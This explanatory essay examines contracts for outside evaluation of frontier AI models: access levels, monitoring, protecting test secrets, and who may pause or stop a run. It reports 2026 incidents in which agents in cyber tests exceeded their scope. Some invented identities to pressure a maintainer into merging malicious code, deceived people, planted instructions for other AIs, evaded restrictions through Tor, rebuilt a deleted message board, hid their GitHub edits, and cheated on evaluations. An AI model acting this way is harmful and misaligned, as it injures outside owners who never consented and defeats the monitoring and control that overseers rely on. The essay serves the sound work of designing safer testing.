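The most useful part of the guidance explains why a company brings in outsiders, since their purpose determines the access they need. Some assessors confirm the company's own work. To rerun its tests, they need a nearly identical model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules. Others check the company's conclusions by different methods, such as attacking the model with representative safeguards in place. Companies also hire specialists, such as biologists, to help design internal tests. These specialists are closer to contractors than to independent evaluators, and a company that cites their work as outside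 scrutiny should make that clear.

The AI Evaluator Forum uses "minimum" to mean the least that an evaluator should get, while the Frontier Model Forum uses it to mean the most, advising that assessors get "only the minimum information necessary". If a contract promises "minimum necessary access" without listing the items, the company will probably read that as an upper limit and the evaluator as a lower one.

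The Frontier Model Forum also leaves the timing and depth of an assessment largely to the developer, and has no terms on stopping a test or withdrawing a model. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) is mainly about how to design tests that give valid results. An agreement based on the industry's guidance would therefore still need its own rules for an emergency.

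### Access levels AL1 to AL3

"Sufficient access" is hard to enforce if nobody defines it. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access for tests of dangerous capabilities and matched them to the standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice. Each level includes everything in the one below it.

| Level | Model access | Information | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
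| AL1 (black-box) | Queries to the model, to copies saved during training and to a version without safety training; its written reasoning; a switch for the filters | System prompt and tools; topics included in or excluded from training; how the filters work and perform; brief statements about the company's own test results | Minor updates and models that pose a low risk |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Fine-tuning, control over how the model picks its words, the probabilities of output tokens, and the filters' responses | Settings and tool configurations; a detailed description of the company's test methods | Releases with a significant jump in capability |
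| AL3 (white-box) | The model's internal activity, fine-tuning with a custom training objective, and direct access to the filters | A breakdown of the training data; full internal test reports and transcripts; the thresholds at which filters act; rules on employees' access | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the test results |

The paper proposes at least 20 business days for AL1 and AL2, and more for AL3. AL1 is therefore more demanding than its position as the lowest level suggests, and SecureBio's four days with Astra would fall far short of it. The paper also describes AL1 as offering "minimal time", which is confusing given the 20-day minimum. An agreement that promises "AL1 access" should copy out the list of items and the number of days.

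Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly feasible for the leading companies, several of which had already offered parts of it. They consider AL3 more speculative because they found no outside evaluator that had tried white-box testing on a closed model. Companies could grant AL3 while keeping the weights on their own servers, since an evaluator can study a model's internal activity through an interface. The paper relies on public information, so companies may have granted more access in private than it records.

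The levels are convenient labels, but a test may need more of one kind of access than another. A company worried about its trade secrets could allow deep access to the model but disclose little about its training. But more of one kind of access does not always make up for less of another. A backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, is very hard to find through queries alone, even for someone who has the entire training dataset. The evaluator should therefore decide what it wants to find out before choosing the access.

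### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI sought equal terms more directly by testing each other's models. Anthropic ran its own tests of undesirable behaviour on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI did the same with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All six models were already public. Each company relaxed some of its models' external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. They published their findings in parallel that August.

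Consent was reciprocal, so each company had to allow roughly what it asked for. Nonprofits, which have no model to offer in return, lack this bargaining power. The published results don't clearly show rivals exaggerating each other's faults or going easy for fear of retaliation, as might be expected. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 too willing to help with simulated misuse, but judged that o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as its own models or better. OpenAI reported that the Claude models refused up to 70 per cent of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more often and made more errors.

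Although both companies had equal permission to test, OpenAI cautioned that exact comparisons were unfair because each company knew its own models far better than its rival's. The exchange also did not cover unreleased models, where a warning could still have changed a decision to launch.

This access depended heavily on its stated purpose. The same summer, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of service. Anthropic said it would still provide access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. A company that both competes with a provider and evaluates its models should have separate credentials for the two roles, and its testing agreement should state that a commercial dispute does not end the test.

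Reciprocal testing between two companies can supplement third-party testing but is a poor replacement for it. The companies sell competing products and share an interest in how the public sees their industry. They can also agree to leave out the same awkward question, with no outsider present to ask it.

### Standard terms against tailored ones

The main worry about standard terms is that a shared minimum becomes the most that any company offers. A company that grants 20 business days can cite the standard to refuse an evaluator who needs 40. Some evidence supports this worry. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found no leading company that appeared to have given outside evaluators more than the 20 days in the EU code. But they also found that evaluators often got much less, so a minimum that companies respected would have helped most evaluators. METR's continuing access to Anthropic's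 systems, which began that October, also shows that a company will sometimes go well beyond a published minimum.

Terms tailored to a single test fit it better than common terms do. A team studying whether a model can help design a virus needs different tools, staff and precautions from one studying whether it can break into a network. Even the format of a report is hard to standardise, and UK AISI lists the flexibility of report templates among the field's open questions.

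But tailored terms favour whoever controls access. As a launch date approaches, an evaluator must accept the company's draft or lose the test. If the contracts are confidential, the evaluator does not know what others got, so it cannot tell whether a refusal reflects company policy or a negotiating position. Standard terms do not remove the provider's advantage if the provider writes them. Anthropic, for example, sorts its evaluators into three tiers, which makes its terms more uniform, but the company still writes the rules. The ARIA agreement lets NIST publish freely partly because NIST wrote it.

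On balance, common minimum terms are better for evaluators than separate negotiations, provided that evaluators help write them and individual tests can go beyond them. Details that vary belong in a separate document.

### A framework agreement with schedules

The usual compromise is a framework agreement, which the parties sign once, and a short schedule for each test. Businesses that repeatedly buy services from the same supplier have long used this structure. The framework contains the rights and duties that should stay the same across tests, while the details of each test go in its schedule, which can often fit on two pages.

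| Subject | In the framework | In the schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The least the evaluator will get, and how it can ask for more | The exact model version, safeguards, tools and information |
| Time | A minimum number of working days, and a right to replace lost ones | Start and end dates |
| Staff | Standards for vetting, and grounds for rejecting someone | Names |
| Emergencies | Who may stop a run, and on what grounds | Contacts on duty, and any extra grounds for stopping |
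| Data | Rules on storage, use and deletion | Where the data will be, and the deletion date |
| Publication | Rights to review, redact and publish | The planned date of the report |
| Legal risk | Safe harbour for good-faith testing | Permission from the owner of each outside target |

If a schedule conflicts with the framework, the framework should prevail. A schedule may give the evaluator more than the framework provides but not less, because otherwise the company could reopen every settled question before each test. If a test requires less access, the schedule should record the reduction and the reason, and the evaluator should be free to publish both.

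A framework is of little value if the provider can refuse every schedule, so it should require the provider to respond to each one within a few working days and give specific reasons for any refusal. Charnock and colleagues propose a similar rule for embedded assessments, in which the company grants requests for further information unless it has a specific reason not to and shares that reason with the evaluator. The framework can also list events that call for a new test, such as a large gain in capability, wider access to tools or a serious incident. It must also require the provider to tell the evaluator when such an event happens, because often only the provider will know.

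A framework between a provider and an evaluator does not bind an environment operator, such as a cloud company, or the owner of an outside target unless they sign it. An operator that hosts many tests can join the framework, while one that hosts a single test can sign the schedule. The owner of an outside target should sign for each test, because permission to attack a server with one model does not cover a later test with a stronger model.

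An evaluator comparing several companies' models can sign the same framework agreement separately with each provider and attach identical schedules. The companies then don't have to show one another their confidential information, and if one leaves, the agreements with the others continue. Some differences in how the models are tested will remain, perhaps because one company cannot offer fine-tuning in time. The evaluator should publish these differences beside the scores, so that readers can tell a safer model from a less thoroughly tested one.

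The framework also needs an expiry or review date. Charnock and colleagues expect their access levels to need revision as companies and evaluators change how they work. A minimum written for chatbots in 2025 would poorly suit agents that can work for days without supervision. An annual review gives evaluators a regular chance to raise the minimum. The old terms should stay in force until both sides agree on new ones, so that a provider can't end testing by prolonging the talks.

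## Monitoring: who may watch a test and keep its records

If a testing agreement confines a model to one sandbox and a short list of machines, somebody has to check that the model stays there. "Monitoring" can mean three activities. In run monitoring, the evaluator or the environment operator watches what the model does. In traffic monitoring, the provider watches the prompts sent to its model and the model's answers. In staff observation, the provider watches the people carrying out the evaluation. The clause "the provider may monitor the evaluation" could permit both traffic monitoring and staff observation, even if the evaluator thought it was agreeing to only one.

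### What each kind of monitoring reveals

Monitoring a run starts with the machines the model works on. An AI agent is a model that uses tools and works through many steps on its own. The environment operator can record all the commands it runs, the files it downloads and the network connections it opens. The evaluator also keeps a transcript of the model's messages. If the provider supplies the model's written reasoning, the transcript may also show why the model acted as it did. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes down its intention to cheat, which is easier to monitor than one that leaves the intention out.

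Evaluators need to monitor test runs so that they can trust the scores as well as keep the test safe. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds the answer key may score as well as one that breaks into the target, and the evaluator may not be able to tell them apart without a transcript.

Monitoring traffic can show a provider more than evaluators might expect. An agent's software sends the result of each command back to the model as part of the next prompt, so if the agent opens a file that contains the evaluator's answer key, the provider receives a copy. Agents can also infer things nobody meant to tell them, and a provider that logs the run receives those inferences too. In an experiment that AISI described in April 2026, its staff put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on their research platform.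 Despite their initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

Providers monitor traffic to catch stolen credentials, dangerous requests and attempts to copy a model by collecting its answers. But a provider can't see a program that an agent leaves running in the background unless the agent asks about it. The provider also doesn't know which machines the agent may attack unless the evaluator shares the list. An attack on a simulated bank may look the same to the provider as an attack on a real one.

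Observing the testers' staff is meant to protect the provider's trade secrets, and it matters mostly in embedded assessments. The provider can log which documents the testers open or have an employee sit with them. This gives the provider no information about the model.

### Secrets on both sides

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, say there is a privacy problem when an evaluator requires information that the model's owner wants to keep private. They call the problem mutual if the owner also requires information that the evaluator wants to keep private. They count assurances as information, so an evaluator may need evidence from the owner that its questions are still secret.

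The paper lists the model's weights, architecture, training methods, training data and safeguards as things a provider may want to keep secret. Some reasons for secrecy are better than others. Training a leading model costs tens of millions of dollars or more, which is a good reason to guard the weights. But a company may also hide its training data to avoid copyright claims, or obscure a model's version so that it can give evaluators one model and customers another.

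Some of these conflicts are easy to resolve. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version of a model an arbitrary identifier, so that evaluators can confirm the version they tested is the one released without learning how it works. Conflicts over training data are harder to resolve. GPT-4 impressed researchers by drawing a unicorn in a programming language for diagrams, but the result is less impressive if its training data contained many similar drawings. Evaluators need some way to search that data to tell whether a model reasoned its way to an answer or reproduced it from training.

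The evaluator's main secret is its test questions. If they end up in training data, a later model may answer them from memory and appear more capable than it is. This can happen by accident, for example if one team stores test prompts in a log that another team later uses for training. Bucknall and colleagues cite the worry about logging as the reason OpenAI's o3 model was tested only on the "semi-private" puzzles of a reasoning test called ARC-AGI and never on the fully held-out set. An evaluator may also hide its scoring method, because a company that knows the method can train a model to do well on it. Questions about hacking or weapons may also need to be kept secret because they may be dangerous in themselves.

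### Four ways to protect the secrets

The simplest remedy is a no-retention term. The provider agrees to delete the evaluator's prompts and the model's answers at once or after a fixed number of days, and never to train on them. The evaluator usually can't check that the provider has kept its promise. Epoch AI, a research organisation, faced this problem with FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems it wrote with OpenAI's funding. In January 2025 Epoch acknowledged that OpenAI had access to a large part of the problems and solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train on them. Epoch planned to verify the scores independently with a separate set that OpenAI had not seen.

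An evaluator can also put a unique string of characters, known as a canary, in its test files. If a later model can complete the string, it was probably trained on the files, although a model that can't complete it may have been trained on them too. No-retention terms also have a safety drawback, because a provider that deletes everything cannot help reconstruct a run that went wrong.

Separating the provider's teams avoids that drawback. The provider keeps the logs, but only its security staff may read them, and those staff may not pass anything to the people who train models or prepare them for tests. Banks and law firms have similar barriers between departments whose clients have conflicting interests. But the test questions remain inside the company, and the same executives may supervise both teams. The evaluator should therefore be able to see a record of everyone who has opened the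 logs.

A trusted intermediary can keep each side's secrets from the other. It receives the model from the provider and the questions from the evaluator, runs the test and returns the scores. But the intermediary then holds both sets of secrets, making it an attractive target for thieves, and few providers would hand over their weights. If the model stays on the provider's servers and the intermediary only forwards the questions, the provider still sees them.

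Technical privacy tools reduce the need to trust anyone. With homomorphic encryption, a computer can process an encrypted question without being able to read it, but the method is currently far too slow for routine use with the largest models. Confidential computing is more practical. The provider and the evaluator load encrypted material into a protected part of a processor, which gives each of them a signed statement identifying the software running there. Both then depend on the chip's manufacturer and on the hardware having no flaws. Bucknall and colleagues explore cryptographic and hardware-based approaches, but find that work on secure evaluation has rarely considered the evaluator's privacy.

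Any tool that prevents the provider from reading the prompts also prevents it from noticing a dangerous run, so whether the provider should be able to read them depends on the test. If an evaluator asks a model 500 fixed questions about virology and gives it no tools, the main risk is that the questions leak, and the provider should keep no readable copy. If an agent can reach the internet with its safeguards off, the danger to the owners of outside systems is more serious than a leak, so the provider's security team should watch the traffic.

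The provider can monitor a safeguards-off test without spoiling it, because a filter can detect a dangerous request and alert someone without blocking the model's answer. The agreement should specify whether "off" means the filter no longer blocks answers or no longer runs at all.

### The AISI incident of July 2026

In July 2026 AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are networks that imitate real-world systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models, including 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI (2026), which published its own account on 4 August, says the agents had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompt named the networks that the agents were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits.

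AISI had switched off the companies' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous help with hacking. It had also given the agents open internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. Virtual machines isolated the agents from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out of them.

Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 actions on the live internet that AISI had not authorised. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. Agents also tried to deceive other people and plant instructions for other AI systems. AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm. It could not be certain when the agents understood that they were acting outside a simulation.

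Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one run. The other five models took none in 44 runs. About one in five Mythos 5 runs was affected, but this is a poor estimate of how often the model would do this elsewhere. Some prompts wrongly led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. The runs also influenced one another, because one agent left accounts and materials online that later agents found and used.

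AISI discovered the problem partly by luck. On the morning of 28 July, its general security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around some restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosts the open-source project. If it had used an ordinary connection, the alert might have come later or not at all. Within minutes of the alert, the evaluation team began to review the agent's activity. Within an hour, AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines, but the unauthorised activity had begun up to three days earlier.

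AISI had no real-time monitoring designed for this evaluation, and it acknowledges that such monitoring could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. It had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It also had not told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet. Clearer instructions might have helped, but some agents went beyond the task even when they had what they needed to solve it properly. Australian government guidance, *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), warns testers against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

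The provider, OpenAI, does not seem to have detected the incident through its own monitoring. It learned of the incident from AISI on 3 August, and in its account it credits AISI's security monitoring with the discovery and mentions no alert of its own. OpenAI promised to review how it sets expectations for monitoring and stop conditions in outside tests. According to Captain Compliance's blog post *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*, Anthropic has since added a real-time classifier to detect a model that aggressively probes its test environment.

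Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compared the AISI case with that summer's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored," he said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, called AISI's experiment "good science and reasonable practice", but agreed that purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start.

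Martin is right about AISI, but a problem can continue after someone notices it. OpenAI's researchers said the agents involved in the Hugging Face break-in had used an internal software system as a message board. The company deleted the board and revoked credentials, but the agents built another board and resumed collaborating.

### What AISI changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October, its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that AISI had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed the design of its evaluations and their environments. AISI could then resume most of its evaluation work. The National Cyber Security Centre supported the changes, which AISI describes as a first phase.

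According to the incident report, AISI planned to make its staff justify internet access for each test, where they had previously granted it by default in this kind of work. The new monitoring would be able to flag or block actions outside the test's scope as they happened. AISI also planned extra checks that an agent could solve each task by the intended route.

Monitoring a hacking test is difficult because the agent is supposed to hack. An alarm for every attempted break-in would also go off during permitted attacks, so the monitor needs the list of permitted targets. The simplest control blocks every address that isn't on the list. But much of the conduct in AISI's incident took place on GitHub, which a tester might reasonably permit as a source of tools. On a permitted site like this, the control has to distinguish between actions, for instance by letting an agent download files but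 not create accounts or post messages.

A second monitor, often another AI model, can read the transcript during the run and alert a person if the agent plans to contact someone. This monitor will miss some things. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood. The network controls should therefore work even if this monitor detects nothing.

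### Why a sample of transcripts is not enough

An evaluator might prefer to save money by reading some of the transcripts after the test. Suppose that AISI had done this and picked 12 of its 122 runs at random. The sample would miss every affected run if all 12 came from the 112 unaffected ones. The chance of this is

(112/122) × (111/121) × … × (101/111) ≈ 0.34.

The reviewers would therefore find nothing wrong about a third of the time. They would also miss any particular run, such as the one with the most serious attack, 90 per cent of the time. They would need to read 31 transcripts to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one affected run, and 116 to have the same chance of including the run with the most serious attack.

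Reviewers are more likely to find affected runs if they sample where they expect trouble. If they drew all 12 transcripts from the 43 runs of Mythos 5, they would have a less than 4 per cent chance of missing all nine affected runs. But they would have to suspect the right model before they started, and by the time they read the transcripts, the agent would already have sent its messages to real people.

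For these reasons, sampling afterwards can't replace monitoring every run. Software can check each action as it happens and scan every transcript at the end, which leaves people free to study the suspicious cases. After its incident, AISI similarly scanned every transcript automatically and had experts analyse them by hand. A random sample is still worth reading, because it may reveal a kind of misconduct that the software doesn't check for.

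### Should provider staff watch the evaluators?

The companies' proposals for protecting trade secrets include having employees observe embedded evaluators and barring those evaluators from working at a rival at the same time, according to Reuters.

The companies' concern is reasonable. Someone who spends months with access to internal systems may learn a training method that a competitor would pay for, and will still remember it after the access ends. An observer could point out which details are confidential before anyone writes them down, and could explain documents that an outsider might misread.

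The main objection is that employees may speak less freely. METR's proposed method for investigating incidents includes interviews with staff, according to Tom's Guide. An engineer who believes that managers ignored a warning has little reason to say so while a colleague listens. This is a plausible prediction, but embedded assessments are too new to show how often it would happen. More than 200 researchers have asked in an open letter for protection from retaliation as one of the conditions for this work.

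Observation also gives the company only limited protection, because an observer cannot tell what a visiting evaluator will remember. A duty of confidentiality that continues after the assessment and a waiting period before an evaluator may join a competitor address that risk more directly. The ban on simultaneous work could help if it applies to individuals. If it applied to whole organisations, METR could not assess both Anthropic and OpenAI, as it now does, and the public would lose an evaluator that has had inside access to both.

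As a compromise, an AI company could have someone present when evaluators look at its most sensitive systems, but stay out of interviews. Older kinds of inspection provide precedents for both. The International Atomic Energy Agency's standard nuclear safeguards agreement lets a state send representatives to accompany inspectors, as long as they do not delay or impede the inspectors' work. American law lets workplace safety inspectors question employees in private. Evaluators should also be able to contact employees without going through a manager, since a private interview offers little protection if the manager arranged it.

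Electronic records of what evaluators open are less intrusive than a person in the room, but they can reveal what the evaluators are investigating. If the managers under review can see that evaluators have opened every email about a particular training run, they can prepare their answers or guess who tipped off the evaluators. Only security staff outside the teams under review should have access to those records.

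### Clauses on access, retention and use

The agreement should cover each kind of record separately. These tests have no standard retention periods, so the periods below are suggestions for negotiation.

| Record | Who may see it, and when | How long to keep it | Permitted uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts and tool logs | Evaluator and environment operator, during the run; provider, for the relevant parts, if the model leaves the agreed scope | One year after the test | Scoring, safety, checking findings and investigating incidents |
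| Network logs | Environment operator, during the run; evaluator, on request | One year after the test | Safety and investigating incidents |
| Prompts and answers on the provider's servers | The provider's security team, during the run | 30 days after the test; no readable copy of secret question sets | Detecting theft, stolen credentials and actions outside the scope |
| Alerts from the provider's filters | The provider's security team and the evaluator, at the same time | One year after the test | Safety and measuring how well the filters work |
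| Records of evaluators' use of internal systems | Security staff outside the teams under review; evaluator, on request | 90 days after the assessment | Investigating a suspected leak |
| Interview notes | Evaluator only | Until any dispute about the report is over | Supporting the findings |

A ban on training should cover all of these records, and the provider should also promise not to use them to prepare a model for the evaluator's next test. The ban needs to bind the provider's contractors, who may store or label data for it.

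One year is longer than NIST's ARIA agreement allows for most of what NIST receives, which it must delete within 60 days of the project's end. The longer period keeps transcripts available for later audits, such as the one AISI began after the July incident to look for similar behaviour that it might have missed in its past evaluations. For the same reason, an incident should suspend every deletion date, including the provider's 30 days, until the investigation is over.

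Evaluators also need a way to check that records are complete. Reuters reported that when METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave them a fuller set of transcripts only on their last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. An agreement can require whoever keeps the logs to number the runs in order and explain any that are missing. The logs should also be on a machine that the agent can't reach. After someone challenged one of AISI's agents, it edited its earlier activity on GitHub to look harmless, and an agent could do the same to a log file.

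Finally, the agreement should name a person who receives the alerts at any hour and has the authority to stop the run. AISI's agents were active for up to three days, including a weekend. If the monitoring fails, that person should suspend the run until the monitoring works again.

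## Pausing or stopping a test, and what must follow an incident

The person who receives an alert needs to know what they may do without asking anyone. A paused run can resume, a stopped run cannot, and ending the test rules out any further runs. The parties should agree who may take each step before the test begins, because afterwards the provider's decision could depend on whether it likes the results. Much of the evidence on how to divide these powers comes from a group of incidents in which nobody used them, because nobody had noticed a problem.

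### The Irregular case

Irregular, a startup with offices in Israel and the United States, builds hacking exercises for AI models. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI reached the internet and compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve hidden data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Irregular supplied the environment. Anthropic's prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither noticed the mistake for months.

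Anthropic began checking its records on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, across three incidents, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations.

According to Anthropic, the incident with Claude Opus 4.7 had the most serious impact. The fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, and in four runs the model attacked the real company, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to go further. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets,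 broke into one company's application, and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that the review's search had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Anthropic found no other case as serious.

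Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI's models had also exploited a real website they mistook for part of an exercise. Meta's model was Muse Spark 1.1. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* reports that Meta blamed a configuration error by Irregular. A spokesperson for Irregular called it the "exact same" problem, according to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’*. ITPro also found Google on Irregular's list of customers, but this does not establish that the fault affected Google's models.

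The companies' accounts do not quite match. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its first three incidents. Irregular may mean that one underlying fault explains them all. As The Record pointed out, Irregular did not say how many incidents there were, so outsiders cannot check this.

### Why the Hugging Face incident was different

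OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation on OpenAI's own machines. OpenAI (2026) reports that the models broke out of an environment that gave them no direct internet access. Irregular's environment was open to the internet from the start. Hugging Face's security team detected the intrusion and stopped it on the company's systems. The models also got into four accounts on four other services, and OpenAI committed to notifying the owners.

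Press accounts sometimes treat the two as the same. eSecurity Planet, for example, lists the Hugging Face break-in first among three incidents with "one supply chain problem", although no outside testing company supplied the environment.

The causes call for different protections. Trying to reach the internet from Irregular's machines before the tests would have revealed the fault. The same check at OpenAI would probably have found nothing, because the models exploited a previously unknown flaw. When a sealed environment fails in this way, the owners of outside systems depend on someone noticing quickly and having the authority to act.

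### The order of decisions

The table sets out one way to divide that authority. The deadlines are suggestions for negotiation.

| Decision | Who may make it | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Raise an alert | Monitoring software, anyone working on the test, or an outside owner who complains | Covers actions outside the agreed scope, unexpected internet access and any failure of the monitoring |
| Pause a run | Provider, evaluator or environment operator, alone | Reasonable suspicion is enough |
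| Tell the others | Whoever paused the run | The other parties within an hour; an affected outside owner within 24 hours of discovery |
| Stop the run for good | Any of the three, alone, if the model has contacted an outside owner's system; otherwise the evaluator | The evaluator keeps the partial results |
| End the test | Provider and evaluator together; either alone if nobody can remove the danger | Written reason, which the evaluator may publish |
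| Resume | Provider, evaluator and environment operator together | Someone has checked the repair |

A low threshold for pausing will produce many false alarms. Irregular puts its incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. If a monitor caught every real incident but also flagged one harmless run in a hundred, 10,000 runs would produce about 100 false alarms and at most one real one. A pause therefore has to be reversible and cause little disruption, because evaluators would soon ignore alarms if every one ended the test.

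Anthropic's decision in July is a good example of pausing on suspicion. It stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and confirmed the three incidents the next day. But it did not notify Irregular until 27 July, four days after stopping. Other companies' models could have been running in the same environment in the meantime. The environment operator should be among the first to hear of a suspected fault, since only the operator can protect its other customers.

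### One party or two?

The provider and the evaluator should each be able to pause a run alone. Requiring both to approve a pause would keep either from interfering with the test for its own ends, but a dangerous run would then continue whenever one of them was asleep, unavailable or unconvinced. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so many tests of this kind will run overnight. A mistaken pause delays the test by a few hours, while mistakenly letting a run continue may harm someone who never agreed to the test.

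The provider could abuse its right to pause a test. Suppose that on the sixth day of a ten-day test, its staff see from the traffic that the model is answering questions about pathogens alarmingly well. If they pause the test "to investigate an anomaly" and the investigation lasts until the access period expires, the provider has ended the test without having to admit it.

Selective stopping can distort the public record badly. Imagine a model that attacks something outside the agreed scope in one run out of ten, and a provider that cancels any test in which this happens and suppresses the results. A test of 20 runs would survive only if all 20 were clean. The chance of that is

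0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12.

Readers would see about one test in eight, and every published test would show a perfectly behaved model.

An evaluator, by contrast, is tempted to keep a test running. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete a set of tests, so a half-day pause may keep it from finishing. A commercial evaluator may also hesitate to interrupt a paying customer's test.

The same clause can address both problems by giving the evaluator replacement time for every pause. The provider then cannot use pauses to shorten the test, and the evaluator loses less by being careful. A provider's pause should lapse after a day unless the provider gives a specific safety reason, such as a named machine that the model tried to reach. "Unexpected results" should not qualify. If the environment operator agrees that the danger is real, the pause continues until someone has removed the danger.

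It also helps to separate the people who can pause a run from those who care about its score. A provider can give this power to its security staff, who see alerts but have no part in launching the model. This won't help much in a small company where everyone reports to the same executive.

### Recording the reason and keeping partial results

Whoever pauses a run should record the time, what they saw, which rule they relied on and whether they had seen any scores. Knowing whether they had seen scores helps an outside reader judge a pause that came just after a bad result. The explanation can be brief at first, because nobody should delay an emergency stop to write a report.

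The evaluator should keep any partial results. The agreement can require the evaluator's report to give the number of runs planned, completed and interrupted, with the reason for each interruption. Scores from before an interruption are still evidence, although they cannot show what the model would have done next. If the parties later repeat the run, they should publish both results, because a second attempt after a repair tests a different environment.

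Preserving a run also means keeping the machine's state. An operator who deletes a virtual machine to stop an agent may delete the only record of which programs the agent started. The operator should disconnect the machine from the network and copy its contents before wiping anything.

Stopping an agent does not necessarily stop its work. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, gives the example of a program that keeps running after the agent that launched it has stopped. The agent may also have scheduled a task or passed work to another agent. Lu proposes that the environment keep a list of everything each agent starts, and that a separate verifier check for running programs, pending tasks and credentials that still work after a shutdown. AISI's incident illustrates the danger of leaving credentials behind. According to OpenAI, one of OpenAI's models reused an access token that another company's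 agent had left in public view.

Lu proposes designs but reports no experiments that measure how well they work. The check is easy to justify because finding out whether a program is still running is far simpler than predicting what it will do.

### When evaluators may keep watching

An evaluator may have good reason to let a run continue after the model breaks a rule. If a model gets out of an inner sandbox but remains inside a larger one that the evaluator controls, the evaluator may learn over the next hour whether the model looks for another exit or recruits other agents. Stopping at the first violation would show that the model misbehaves but not how far it would go.

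Lu would allow this kind of observation in a safely contained environment. The run must stop if it could affect real systems or people outside, if it exceeds the agreed limits, or if nobody can monitor it adequately any longer. The evaluator may therefore choose to let a run continue only if someone has checked the outer boundary. Anthropic and Irregular believed they had such a boundary, so belief alone should not be enough.

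The evaluator should be required to stop a test as soon as the model contacts an outside owner's system. The owner did not agree to take part, and what the evaluator learns about the model does not compensate the owner for a stolen password. The evaluator also cannot count on the model to stop itself. Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that its target was real, but it never stopped for that reason. Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing its package would be wrong if the internet were real, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. The internal research model did stop, but when Anthropic later reran it from points in the transcript, it continued the attack in most cases, so it may have stopped by luck.

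Stopping a run also loses less evidence than it seems to, because an evaluator can often learn what would have happened next without putting strangers at risk. Anthropic reran its models from chosen moments in the recorded incidents and changed the clues they saw. It also rebuilt part of the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation, in which Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 per cent of the time, against about 30 per cent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic warns that behaviour in a simulation may not carry over to the real world.

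Some testers want more realism than a closed environment offers. In Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026), Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, argues that measuring a model's abilities requires conditions as close as possible to the actual threat. His argument supports controlled internet access in some tests, but it does not justify continuing an attack on someone who has not consented, because evaluators can put their own targets online.

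The clause needs to define contact. If only a successful break-in counted, the research model could have scanned nearly 9,000 strangers' systems before anyone had to stop it. But if every connection counted, a model with permission to browse would trigger a stop by opening a news page. A workable definition covers any attempt to log in, probe for weaknesses, change data or send a message without the system owner's permission.

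### How fast is fast enough?

OpenAI had a chance to try out its new monitoring in September 2026, when a model in training reached the live internet. Business Today reports that the system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. That makes

15 + 3 = 18 minutes

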